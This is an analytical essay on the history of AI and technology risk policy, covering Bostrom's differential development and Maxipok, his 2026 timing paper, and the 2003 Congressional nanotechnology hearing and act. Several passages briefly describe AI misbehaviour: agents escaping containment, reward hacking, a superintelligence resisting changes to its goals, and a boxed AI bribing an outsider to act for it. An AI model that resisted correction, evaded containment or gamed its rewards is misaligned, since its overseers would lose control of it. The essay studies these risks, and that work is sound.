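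Withholding a model from the public is also a limited safeguard. The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, and OpenAI acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. It is also unclear whether the researchers' judgement alone led OpenAI to withhold the model. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, at a time of new pressure on companies to answer for the misuse of their models. Yudkowsky favoured informal pressure, but government pressure is stronger because a government can legislate if companies ignore it.

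Competition can also stop able researchers from acting on their judgement. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reported in 2025 that OpenAI might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A rule that bound every rival would remove the reason OpenAI gave for relaxing its standards. Yudkowsky gives no good answer to this argument for regulation in his chapter, because he assumed that safety would be too small a burden for a careless rival to gain much by skipping it.

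## Nick Bostrom's policy of changing the order in which technologies arrive, 2002

A rule must apply across borders to bind every rival, and Nick Bostrom, then at Yale University, built his policy around that difficulty. In a paper published in March 2002, he argued for international agreements, using force as a last resort, and changing the order in which dangerous and protective technologies arrive.

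### Risks that leave no second attempt

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks into six categories by scope and intensity. Scope is whether a risk threatens one person, a local group or all of humanity. Intensity is whether the harm is endurable, meaning that people can recover from it or find ways to cope, or terminal, meaning that it kills them or cripples them for good. A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. The categories do not depend on probability, so a large asteroid impact counts as an existential risk however unlikely it is.

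By this definition, a peaceful world government that stopped technological progress for ever would be an existential disaster, because it would permanently limit what people could become, while a Nazi-style empire that ruled for a decade would not, because humanity could eventually recover. Joy's relinquishment might therefore count as an existential disaster if it were complete and permanent. That conclusion depends on sharing Bostrom's hope for a "posthuman" civilisation of people with greatly enhanced minds and bodies.

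Societies usually learn to manage a danger by suffering from it. Investigators study a plane crash, and the next plane is safer. After an existential disaster, nobody could use the lesson. Bostrom added that people's fears and institutions developed in response to dangers such as epidemics and wars, which humanity survived. He wanted governments to anticipate new threats and pay for prevention before anyone had proof. The drawback is that a government acting this early may never find out whether its precautions were necessary.

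Bostrom observed in a note that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the risk from large ones, but he thought most of the serious existential risks had no such precedent. AI now has some smaller failures to learn from, including the escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026. These show that containment can fail, but not how often such a failure would be fatal.

### The subgoal error

Bostrom's list of sudden extinctions, which Yudkowsky had cited, placed "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which people might unknowingly be living. Bostrom meant the order as a basis for discussion. The ranking understates his concern about AI, because he listed flawed superintelligence again among the disasters that humanity's successors might survive with most of their potential lost. He put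 the total probability of an existential disaster at 25 per cent or more, which he called a subjective opinion.

The error he had in mind was turning a subgoal into a supergoal. A machine pursues a supergoal for its own sake and a subgoal only because it serves the supergoal. Someone who asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem wants the answer for some further purpose, and would not want it at the cost of their life. For that person, solving the problem is a subgoal. If the programmers make it the machine's supergoal, nothing limits what the machine may do to reach it. In Bostrom's example, the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked the question. Vinge's prisoner wanted to be free, but a machine without that wish could still do this if it were very capable and had the wrong goal.

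Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explained why the makers of a superintelligence might be unable to correct a mistake in its goals afterwards. A superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips would expect fewer paperclips if someone changed that goal, so it would resist. The same reasoning reassured him that a friendly superintelligence would not choose to become unfriendly, and he recommended giving the machine one explicit top goal. But following this advice would make a bad goal as hard to change as a good one. Yudkowsky had tried to avoid this problem by having his AI treat its programmers' statements about morality as evidence that might be mistaken.

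The example no longer applies literally because companies do not write a top goal into today's models, but the reward hacking that OpenAI describes is a similar, milder problem.

### Why he thought bans were not enough

Safety from extinction is a global public good. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay, so markets tend to supply too little of it. *Existential Risks* calls for an international framework that would share the cost fairly or, failing that, supply roughly the right amount of safety. Bostrom also noted that such a framework could fail if it needed every state to join, because each would have a reason to hold out for a bribe and the others might be unable to pay every bribe.

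Bostrom thought it would be extremely hard to enforce a ban completely if the work needed neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, because stopping 99 per cent of them prevents nearly all the damage. But a single release of a tiny robot that copies itself in the wild could be fatal. If each of 190 states independently had a 99 per cent chance of enforcing a ban, the chance that all of them would succeed would be 0.99^190, or about 15 per cent. The weapons treaties Joy cited had survived violations only because no violation had yet killed everyone.

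This discouraging arithmetic applies only where one breach is enough to defeat a ban. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thought Bostrom too dismissive of partial measures. Locks on a house are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Nielsen also suggested that public opposition had made some kinds of nuclear technology with large commercial potential too expensive to develop. An imperfect ban can also delay a technology, which is valuable if someone uses the time to build a defence.

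### Force as a last resort

Bostrom proposed that states should be ready to use force before a disaster, without general agreement and, if necessary, against a country that had attacked nobody. His example concerns nanotechnology rather than AI. In it, a leading laboratory has just built a general-purpose assembler, and experts can predict that dangerous replicators will be much easier to build than a defence against them. Designs for the replicators may already be on the internet, and other laboratories will soon have their own assemblers.

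In that situation, Bostrom wanted states to limit the uses of assemblers temporarily and monitor them thoroughly until a defence was in place. He hoped most countries would agree. Any country that refused would face pressure, then threats, and finally an attack no larger than necessary, perhaps with compensation for its people. He argued that developing assemblers without adequate regulation was an act of aggression, because it would endanger the rest of the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions.

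The conclusion is hard to reject if every premise is true, but the attacking state would have to judge the premises itself, from secret and incomplete information. A year after the paper appeared, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, citing weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. Bostrom's case requires a much greater danger than anyone alleged in Iraq, but a greater danger makes it easier to justify acting on weak evidence.

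Bostrom did not extend the argument to AI, and in the same paper he recommended getting superintelligence early. Someone confident that a particular AI project would kill everyone could still use the argument.

### Changing the order

If states cannot stop a technology, they may still be able to affect when it arrives. Bostrom's policy, which he called differential technological development, was to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For nanotechnology, defences should be in place before many independent powers can attack. For biology, governments should promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible. The policy goes further than Yudkowsky's selective support because it also includes slowing down dangerous technologies.

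Bostrom wanted to speed up superintelligence, among other technologies. He argued that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that it could reduce other risks by advising on policy and by shortening the period in which nanotechnological weapons existed without a defence. Nanotechnology would do little to reduce the risk from superintelligence, so he wanted superintelligence to come first, as Yudkowsky had. His main exception was that nanotechnology would make it much easier to copy a human mind from a brain to a computer, so it might deserve to come first if that was the safer route to superintelligence.

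In his 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that if superintelligence came first and went well, it could remove the risk from nanotechnology, so humanity would face one great danger rather than the two it would face if nanotechnology came first. He concluded that the way to minimise the overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

But being careful takes time. Let *a* be the risk from superintelligence if it comes first, *n* the risk from nanotechnology, and *b* the risk from superintelligence if it comes second. Superintelligence should come first if 1 − *a* is greater than (1 − *n*) × (1 − *b*). The numbers below are invented to show how the answer changes.

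| Risk from superintelligence if first (*a*) | Risk from nanotechnology (*n*) | Risk from superintelligence if second (*b*) | Chance of survival, superintelligence first | Chance of survival, nanotechnology first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 20% | 80% | 72% |
| 20% | 10% | 5% | 80% | 85.5% |
| 20% | 30% | 5% | 80% | 66.5% |
| 20% | 1% | 15% | 80% | 84.2% |

In the top row, which is the case Bostrom described, waiting does not make superintelligence safer, so developing it sooner carries less total risk. In the second row, researchers use the extra time to cut the risk from superintelligence from 20 to 5 per cent, and waiting is safer. With a 10 per cent risk from nanotechnology, waiting is safer only if the risk from superintelligence falls below about 11 per cent. In the third row, developing superintelligence sooner is again safer, because nanotechnology is so dangerous that few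 gains in AI safety could make up for facing it without superintelligence. Waiting could even make superintelligence more dangerous, since Bostrom expected nanotechnology to produce very powerful computers and Yudkowsky thought that faster computers would help careless developers.

The table also assumes that if superintelligence goes well, it removes all the risk from nanotechnology. Nielsen objected that superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders. If it raised the risk in the top row from 10 to 20 per cent, the chance of survival would be 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, and it would be worse for superintelligence to arrive first than second.

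The bottom row is closest to what happened. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, so the danger that Bostrom gave as his main reason for haste now looks remote. If the other risk is only 1 per cent, waiting is safer once it cuts the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point. Other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, could still make a long delay harmful. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs such background dangers, which add risk every year, against the one-time risk of launching a superintelligence. Roughly, waiting is better as long as another year of safety work removes more risk than the year adds. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

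### Maxipok

All these comparisons are based only on the chance of avoiding an existential disaster. Bostrom turned this into a rule of thumb called Maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. Under Maxipok, a policy with a 90 per cent chance of an adequate future is better than one with an 85 per cent chance of a splendid future.

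Maximin sounds like maxipok but leads to very different choices. It is the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Since no action can remove every existential risk, the worst result of every action includes extinction, and the only difference left to consider is how pleasant life would be beforehand. Bostrom joked that everyone should then start partying as if there were no tomorrow. Maxipok avoids this because it takes into account how likely the worst result is, so cutting the risk of extinction from 20 to 10 per cent counts as a great improvement.

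Maxipok treats all okay outcomes alike. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) objected that this makes sense only if nearly every future is either close to worthless or close to the best possible. They argued that particular values, institutions and distributions of power could become locked in during the coming century, so people could improve the long-term future without making survival more likely. Bostrom's definition already covers the worst of these cases, since a permanent tyranny that wasted most of humanity's potential would not be okay, but the objection holds for okay futures that differ greatly in value. Bostrom had offered maxipok only as a heuristic, and one reader of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that it may be valuable as one even if its strong form is false.

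### Who decides, and whether anyone can steer

Differential development requires someone to decide which technologies are protective, and informed people disagree. Nielsen gave the example of the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed in the 1980s. It would have defended the United States, but many analysts thought it would also make an American first strike more likely by reducing the fear of retaliation. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting because it makes rules easier to enforce. He knew that dictators could abuse it, and wanted citizens to be able to monitor the agencies that used it on them. Nielsen, however, expected surveillance to increase risk by default.

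Whether a technology is classed as protective can also change with fashion. Nielsen suspected that few people in 2024 would still count work on superintelligence as protective, and wondered whether it had seemed so in 2002 because nanotechnology was then the more familiar fear. He recommended that independent evaluators from varied backgrounds keep reassessing these judgements. That would help, but it does not settle who acts on the assessment when the evaluators disagree. Bostrom admitted that how much "we" can affect depends on whom "we" refers to.

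A second doubt is whether anyone can change the order at all. Bostrom later conjectured that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide (the "technology completion conjecture"). But in a passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which *Differential technological development* quotes, he argued that funding can still influence when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context, and that these things matter too.

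Some historical evidence supports Bostrom's policy. Sandberg pointed out in *Differential Technology Development* that nothing obvious required long sea voyages to come before vaccines, and that the opposite order could have prevented huge epidemics in the Americas. Some bans have also worked in advance. In 1995 states agreed to prohibit laser weapons designed to blind people, which no one had yet used in battle. Sandberg found that bans tend to succeed when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide. Advanced AI meets only the first of these conditions.

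Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, cited low-emission energy as a case where changing the timing of technologies can reduce harm. They concluded that foreseeing a technology's effects and altering its timing are both "sometimes viable". This answers the claim that steering technology is impossible, but AI is harder to steer than energy. Solar power can replace a coal plant without anyone first building a better coal plant, whereas researchers may need a powerful AI to learn how to make it safe.

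### Bostrom's view in 2026

This last problem is central to Bostrom's 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Some writers had compared building a superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, because everyone now alive will eventually die and a superintelligence might cure ageing.

Bostrom's simplest model assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If launching superintelligence has probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 per cent. These figures compare launching now with never launching, so they do not show that anyone should accept such a risk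 when waiting could reduce it.

A second model allows for waiting. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong tabulates its results. If the initial risk is 20 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months. If the initial risk is 50 per cent, the best delay is 9.4 years. If safety work removes only 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the best choice in both cases is to launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk too little.

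The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It represents 40 years of remaining life as a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. The actual rate is lower because most people die late in life. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. At that rate, the best delay in the eight-month case would be several years.

The model also counts only people who are already alive. Under Maxipok, a launch with a 97 per cent risk would make sense only if every later launch offered worse odds. Bostrom left the analysis from the standpoint of existential risk for future work, which he said might never get done. He acknowledged that his earlier work had shown even very long delays could be worthwhile from that standpoint. The new paper therefore answers a narrower question more than it reverses his earlier position, but it leaves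 out most of what made extinction seem so terrible to him in 2002.

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, had praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a possible historic alarm bell. In *Full speed ahead*, he called *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI, a position he found abhorrent in present circumstances. A reader commenting on the paper objected to its comparison with surgery, because a social planner, not the patient, decides when to operate. The criticism is fair, since a patient can refuse an operation but nobody could opt out of the launch of a superintelligence.

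Bostrom's advice is more cautious than one would expect from the 97 per cent figure. He sums it up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then be ready to pause before using it fully. He expects safety research to advance fastest in the weeks and months after researchers have the actual system to study, and then to slow down. In many of his scenarios, the best choice is to pause at that stage for a few months to a few years. If he is wrong about that burst of progress, developers would reach the most dangerous stage early and gain little from pausing there.

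Bostrom now lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, exempt the military, become permanent, or let chips and algorithms improve until AI advances explosively once the pause ends. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use some of its lead to take precautions, since such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up, but he notes that present leads are a few months at most. A government moratorium could last longer, but with more risk of bureaucracy and military control. A worldwide ban would need strict enforcement, which he fears could lead towards totalitarianism, while a looser ban would leave development to the least cooperative states. He also suggests a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

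## The US Congress takes up the question, 2003

Bostrom wanted governments to study new dangers before anyone had proof of them. In 2003 the US Congress did so for superhuman AI, in a small way, because it was already spending heavily on nanotechnology. Representatives Sherwood Boehlert and Michael Honda had introduced H.R. 766, a bill to coordinate and authorise funding for federal nanotechnology research. The bill also called for research on "societal and ethical concerns", and on 9 April 2003 the House Science Committee held a hearing on what those might be.

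*The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), the transcript of a House Committee on Science hearing, includes a background paper that traces the public debate to Joy and Michael Crichton. According to the paper, many experts thought Joy's predictions belonged in science fiction. Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* describes swarms of intelligent, self-copying robots that hunt people. Boehlert, who chaired the committee, said he did not share the fear of gray goo. The committee's written questions to its witnesses did not mention AI.

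### The hearing of 9 April 2003

The committee heard four witnesses. Kurzweil spoke first, followed by Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University whose centre studied how nanomaterials behave in the body and the environment. The other two were Langdon Winner, a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, and Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute.

The witnesses were talking about different technologies. Colvin was worried about tiny particles already sold in products such as sunscreen, whose effects on health nobody had studied properly. Peterson and Kurzweil were mostly concerned with molecular manufacturing, which they expected in a couple of decades. In his opening statement, Kurzweil named AI as one of the technologies that would increasingly overlap with nanotechnology, and in his written testimony he predicted that computers would have more capacity than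 the human brain by the 2020s. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, followed up by asking the witnesses directly about superhuman intelligence.

Sherman used most of his five minutes to explain why that mattered. He called intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe" because it had given people the fusion bomb. Governments had needed a system to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, he said, less than a decade after Einstein warned President Roosevelt that they were possible. He also described the war in Iraq, then three weeks old, as a "technology control project" meant to stop the wrong people from doing the wrong kinds of science. He argued that anyone who thought it foolish for a government to control science should notice that the United States was doing it by force.

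He then asked each witness how long any branch of nanotechnology would take to produce an intelligence surpassing any known human's. He told them to pick a number "longer than anyone will hold you to account for", saying Congress would forget it within a decade. Kurzweil said 26 years (2029) and Colvin said 45 (2048). Peterson said 25 to 30 (2028 to 2033) and added that she was surprised to hear the question in Congress. Winner said he hoped it would never happen.

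These answers are weak evidence about when superhuman AI would arrive. The witnesses had a few seconds each to answer, and Sherman did not say how anyone would recognise such an intelligence. Only Kurzweil, of them, had built a career in AI. Colvin said later in the hearing that forecasts thirty years ahead were too uncertain to study with much accuracy.

Winner instead addressed whether anyone should build such a thing. He feared that researchers were on their way to creating a successor to the human species and asked why the public should pay for it. Kurzweil replied that people with Parkinson's disease already had computers in their brains, and that the technology would enhance humanity rather than replace it. When Sherman remarked that the two men disagreed about what a human being is, Winner asked who would get to decide. He said that most of the world's six billion people had no part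 in these projects and might want a say.

That is a good question about consent, but nobody in the discussion asked what a superhuman machine would do if its makers gave it the wrong goals, which was much of what had worried Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

### Open debate, citizen panels or rules

Kurzweil wanted Congress to fund discussion and defence. He told the committee that existing health and environmental rules could deal with the nanotechnology of the near future, and that drug regulation was slowing defences against engineered diseases. He asked for public forums and analysis by people from many disciplines, with "real funding to do that, not bureaucracy and regulation". He again cited the response to computer viruses as evidence that defence could work without rules.

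Winner objected that computer viruses stay inside certain kinds of systems, while the products of nanotechnology would enter people's bodies and the biosphere. He wanted researchers to test these products on a limited scale first, and he preferred technologies with reversible effects. Of all the testimony at the hearing, this came closest to Bostrom's concern about disasters that leave no second attempt. Applied to AI, Winner's standard would count heavily against superintelligence, which may be impossible to switch off once it exists.

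By the end of the hearing, Kurzweil himself had accepted some regulation. He mentioned his idea of fine-grained relinquishment and said that a few especially dangerous things needed rules. He cited research into making ordinary flu viruses more destructive but gave no example from AI.

Winner proposed that Congress create citizen panels, small groups of ordinary people with no stake in the outcome, chosen much as courts choose juries. The panels would read documents, question researchers, hear opposing arguments and write reports with policy advice. Winner drew on the history of nuclear power, whose planners had avoided public discussion of cost, safety and waste. When those problems became widely known in the 1970s and 1980s, public support collapsed. He wrote that bioethicists "rarely say 'no'", and he did not trust professional ethicists to do the panels' job because they tended to become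 too friendly with the scientists they studied.

Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, thought this would put "sociology and literature majors" in charge of engineers. He accused the witnesses of "injecting bureaucracy into the sciences" and predicted that panels would give a platform to the people who had turned Europe against genetically modified food. Kurzweil answered that a panel and a lot of public discussion might be better than the complete breakdown Europe had seen.

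Rohrabacher probably overestimated the danger, since a panel that can only give advice cannot stop much research. For the same reason, it would offer little protection against a reckless developer. Winner's argument also assumes that a technology needs public acceptance to succeed. That is true of a power station or a new food, but not of a superintelligence that a laboratory keeps for its own use.

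David Wu, an Oregon Democrat, made the best case for rules. He described the treaty banning nuclear tests, which many nations had agreed to, as "nothing but a ban on experimentation". He put the Church's treatment of Galileo at the other extreme. He thought most decisions lay between the two, and that scientists and engineers had no stronger vote on them than anyone else. Wu did not say where AI belonged, but the test ban is a counterexample to the claim that governments never restrict research by agreement.

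Peterson argued the opposite, that delay could be dangerous. She wrote in her testimony that a project to achieve molecular manufacturing would at that time have to be large, and therefore easy for outsiders to watch. As tools improved around the world, smaller groups could do the same work in places that were hard to monitor. She concluded that the safest course might be a fast, well-funded project that every interested party could observe, alongside work on verifying arms control. Yudkowsky's argument about cheaper computers is very similar, and both arguments leave out the possibility that governments could monitor or restrict the tools as well as the project, in which case waiting need not make the work harder to watch.

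### The proposal to reserve 5 per cent

Colvin said that research into harm would not happen by itself, because most scientists would rather cure cancer than discover that a new material causes it, and funding agencies have little reason to advertise the drawbacks of what they pay for. The Environmental Protection Agency spent about 5 million dollars a year on nanotechnology, but it had set aside nothing to study environmental harm until the previous year, when it allotted 500,000 dollars. She guessed that less than 1 per cent of the nearly 1 billion dollars in federal nanotechnology funding went to societal, ethical and environmental questions. The Human Genome Project had reserved 3 to 5 per cent for such work, and both she and Kurzweil recommended doing the same.

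Sherman and Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat whose district included Rice University, turned this into an amendment that would have reserved at least 5 per cent of the money for research on societal and ethical implications. The bill authorised about 2.36 billion dollars over three years, so 5 per cent would have been about 118 million dollars.

The House Committee on Science rejected the amendment by voice vote on 1 May 2003, according to its report on the bill, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003) reported that members had argued over whether Congress should fix an amount at all. Their doubt was reasonable, because the National Science Foundation had invited proposals of this kind in 2001, received few and funded none, so a fixed share might have paid for poor work. But researchers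 are unlikely to prepare good proposals in a field that has no funding.

Sherman thought the decision shortsighted. In The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003), he pointed out that the United States had used nuclear weapons within six years of Einstein's warning, and said that this time "the Einsteins out there" owed society more notice. He was then at least as worried about genetic engineering as about computers. He wondered whether people would recognise a 900-pound creature with two 50-pound brains as one of them, and suggested that one of humanity's last important choices might be whether a carbon-based or a silicon-based species would replace it.

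The committee also rejected an amendment by Eddie Bernice Johnson, another Texas Democrat, that would have required citizen panels. It accepted several milder changes. Nanotechnology research centres would have to include work on societal and ethical concerns, and the government would have to report its annual spending on them. Sherman added "the possible development of nonhuman intelligence" to the concerns that researchers should study.

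In its report, the committee asked for work on technologies that might create entities "with intelligence surpassing that of the average human today". This is a much lower threshold than the one in Sherman's question at the hearing. A machine could be more intelligent than the average person and still be far less capable than the best scientists, who would matter most to an intelligence explosion.

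### What the act required

President Bush signed the final bill into law on 3 December 2003 as Public Law 108-153. It provided for nearly $3.7 billion of research (Carlson, 2003, *Congress Greenlights Nanotechnology R&D Measure*). The text came from the Senate, whose wording on AI was more specific than the House's.

Section 2(b)(10) of the US Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) requires the national nanotechnology programme to ensure that "ethical, legal, environmental, and other appropriate societal concerns" "are considered during the development of nanotechnology". These concerns include "the potential use of nanotechnology in enhancing human intelligence" and its potential use "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".

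The act sets out four ways of doing this. The programme must establish research on societal concerns and publish the results, and its research centres must include activities that address them. It must also combine this work with technical research "insofar as possible". Finally, it must hold regular public discussions, for which the act suggests "citizens' panels, consensus conferences, and educational events, as appropriate". The act therefore kept Winner's panels as an option, after the House committee had refused to make them compulsory.

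Another provision, section 5(c), ordered a one-time study of whether nanotechnology needed standards, guidelines or strategies to ensure its responsible development. The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, was to cover self-copying machines, defensive technologies, the enhancement of human intelligence and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. The House committee would have allowed six years for a similar study, but the final act made the study part of a review due by 10 June 2005.

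The act imposed duties on the federal programme and the bodies that took part in it, but it set no binding rules for AI developers. A company that developed AI with its own money had no new obligation, and neither did a university laboratory working on AI without nanotechnology funds. The act did not define "human capacity", limit research or penalise anyone for building a dangerous machine. Officials had to consider superhuman AI, but they did not have to change anything as a result.

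The clause also depended on a connection between AI and nanotechnology that turned out to be weak. Kurzweil testified that ordinary electronics had already become nanotechnology by one common definition, which covers features smaller than 100 nanometres. AI runs on such chips, but a programme that funds research on materials and devices has little influence over the people who write and train the software.

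### What the agencies and the National Academies did

The National Research Council published its review, *A Matter of Size*, in 2006, after the deadline. Its advice on responsible development concentrated on health, safety and the environment, where there were materials to test. The review also found that nobody could yet reliably predict what molecular manufacturing could eventually do. Peterson had asked Congress for a study of whether that technology was feasible, and the House committee had agreed. But the final act required a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves, and chemists already knew this was possible.

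The National Science Foundation did more to carry out the instruction to involve the public. In 2005 it funded centres for the study of nanotechnology in society at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. In 2008 the Arizona centre helped run a forum in which ordinary people at six sites questioned experts about human enhancement and wrote recommendations. The forum was close to what Winner had wanted, but its main subject was the half of the clause about improving people, not superhuman AI.

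It is hard to blame the agencies for this. In 2005, nanoparticles were already in shops, but no one could show an official a machine close to human intelligence or explain how nanotechnology would produce one. Colvin had argued at the hearing that dealing honestly with near-term hazards would build the public trust needed for harder questions later. But those hazards took most of the attention, leaving very little for the harder question about AI.

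The clause remained in law after most of the interest in it had faded. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, many of the act's provisions have no end date, although its spending authorisations stopped after the 2008 financial year. The words about AI that exceeds human capacity were still in the 2018 edition of the US Code, the official collection of federal law. Throughout that time, the law directed officials to consider superhuman AI but gave them no power to act on it.

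### Sherman's later warnings

Sherman returned to the subject in *Engineered Intelligence*, a keynote speech he gave at a healthcare technology conference in December 2007 and published in revised form in October 2013. Sherman (2007) called engineered intelligence more explosive than even the spread of nuclear weapons. He recalled the last time a more intelligent species appeared, when modern humans met the Neanderthals, and observed that "It did not work out so well for the Neanderthals."

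The speech deals with the danger from AI more directly than the hearing had. Sherman expected intelligent computers to help design more intelligent ones, which is Good's argument in brief. He also argued that a malevolent machine would be dangerous even inside a box, because somebody outside would act as its hands "in return for a good stock tip". This objection to confinement is more persuasive than Vinge's thought experiment, since it requires only one greedy person rather than an extraordinarily clever machine.

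Sherman was less convincing about how to make the machine safe. He took comfort in the idea that a computer could be intelligent without being ambitious, by which he meant an instinct to survive and a desire to change the world in order to survive. He contrasted his washing machine, which did not seem to care whether he turned it off, with his pet mouse, which did. He had therefore urged DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop useful computers that lacked self-awareness or at least ambition. But Bostrom's paperclip machine would resist being turned off even without a survival instinct, because almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running.

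Sherman also made the 2003 testimony sound firmer than it was. He described a consensus that computers would exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years, although Colvin had said 45 years and Winner had declined to give a date. He was still citing the answers ten years later, though he had joked that Congress would forget them within a decade.

Sherman believed that with enough planning, people could have powerful computers and the benefits of biotechnology without creating a new level of intelligence, and could then pause to decide whether they wanted one. He did not ask for a particular law, but Sanders and Casar's 2026 bill would impose a similar pause. Sherman's main fear was that philosophers, ethicists and the public would ignore the problem until it arrived.

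### The forecasts in 2026

By December 2026, none of the dates the witnesses predicted had arrived. The earliest was Peterson's, 2028. But her forecast and Kurzweil's look much more plausible than they did in 2003, especially now that AI is speeding up AI research. If this continues, Colvin's forecast of 2048 will probably be too late.

Whether AI has already passed the threshold depends partly on the definition used. Today's models exceed the average person at many intellectual tasks, which is roughly what the House committee had in mind. Sherman asked about surpassing any known human intelligence, which a machine could do in mathematics or programming well before it did so in everything else. The act's phrase, "exceeds human capacity", could refer to either standard.

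Kurzweil and Peterson were much less successful at predicting nanotechnology. Peterson cited estimates that a focused project could achieve molecular manufacturing in 10 to 15 years, but no government funded such a project, so nobody tested those estimates. Kurzweil, whose forecast did not depend on such a project, told the committee that the 2020s would be part of nanotechnology's golden age, when people could make almost any product for pennies a pound and keep their bodies healthy indefinitely. Nothing like that has happened. Colvin, who gave the latest date for AI, was right to doubt that self-copying machines were coming soon.

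Kurzweil made all these forecasts by extending exponential trends. The method worked well for one technology and badly for another, so his success with AI is not a strong reason to trust it elsewhere. He also expected superhuman AI to come from copying the design of the human brain, with help from nanotechnology. The leading systems of 2026 came instead from training large models on enormous amounts of data, so even a strict law on nanotechnology would not have covered them.

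Sherman had asked for more warning than the six years Einstein gave Roosevelt. Congress had more than twenty years between the hearing and the Sanders–Casar bill, but the bill's sponsors still had to propose a department to write the basic rules.

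## Bill Hibbard against the Singularity Institute, 2003

Sherman's hearing also set off a discussion on SL4. According to Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, people there who were working towards the Singularity resisted regulation as interference with their research. Hibbard wanted far more regulation than any witness had asked for. On 9 May 2003, a month after the hearing, he posted his critique of SIAI's guidelines to SL4 and to another list for AI researchers. Yudkowsky replied the next day, and the argument lasted three weeks.

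Hibbard's field was visualisation. He was the main author of Vis5D, a program that turns scientific data such as weather forecasts into three-dimensional animations. He had followed AI since taking a course in it in 1969. In the interview *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2015), he said he had lost a bet, made in 1983, that a computer would beat the world Go champion by 2013. A computer did so only three or four years after that deadline.

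Hibbard's book *Super-Intelligent Machines* came out in 2002, after an article of the same name (Hibbard, 2001) had summarised a draft. He expected intelligent machines within about a century and thought Kurzweil's estimate of thirty years too optimistic. He thought they would develop in the servers behind the internet. Because the value of a network is supposed to rise with the square of the number of its users, he expected intelligent servers to tend towards monopoly, with one or a few minds in constant touch with everybody.

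Hibbard worried more about inequality than about escape. He wrote that the highest IQ in history was about 200, or twice the average, while the largest computer might have 10,000 or 100,000 times the power of an average one. An IQ of 200 does not mean twice the intelligence, but his point still holds. If people can buy intelligence as they buy computers, the rich will have vastly more of it. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) called for a broad political movement to prevent this by regulating the machines' goals.

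### Whose values the machines would have

Hibbard applied this worry to SIAI's trust in the best researchers. He argued that the largest AIs would be the most dangerous, and that their owners would choose their values. A corporation would build a machine that valued profit, and a government one that valued political and military power. Researchers with better motives could not prevent this, because they would publish their ideas, sell them or develop them for an employer. The most powerful AIs would run on "the $5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations", not on the $5,000 computers on researchers' desks.

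A government might also seize the work. *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005) gave the example of George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977 and received an order to keep it secret. Officials withdrew the order within months, after protests. The case therefore supports Hibbard in two ways, by showing that a government can take control of research and that public pressure can restrain it.

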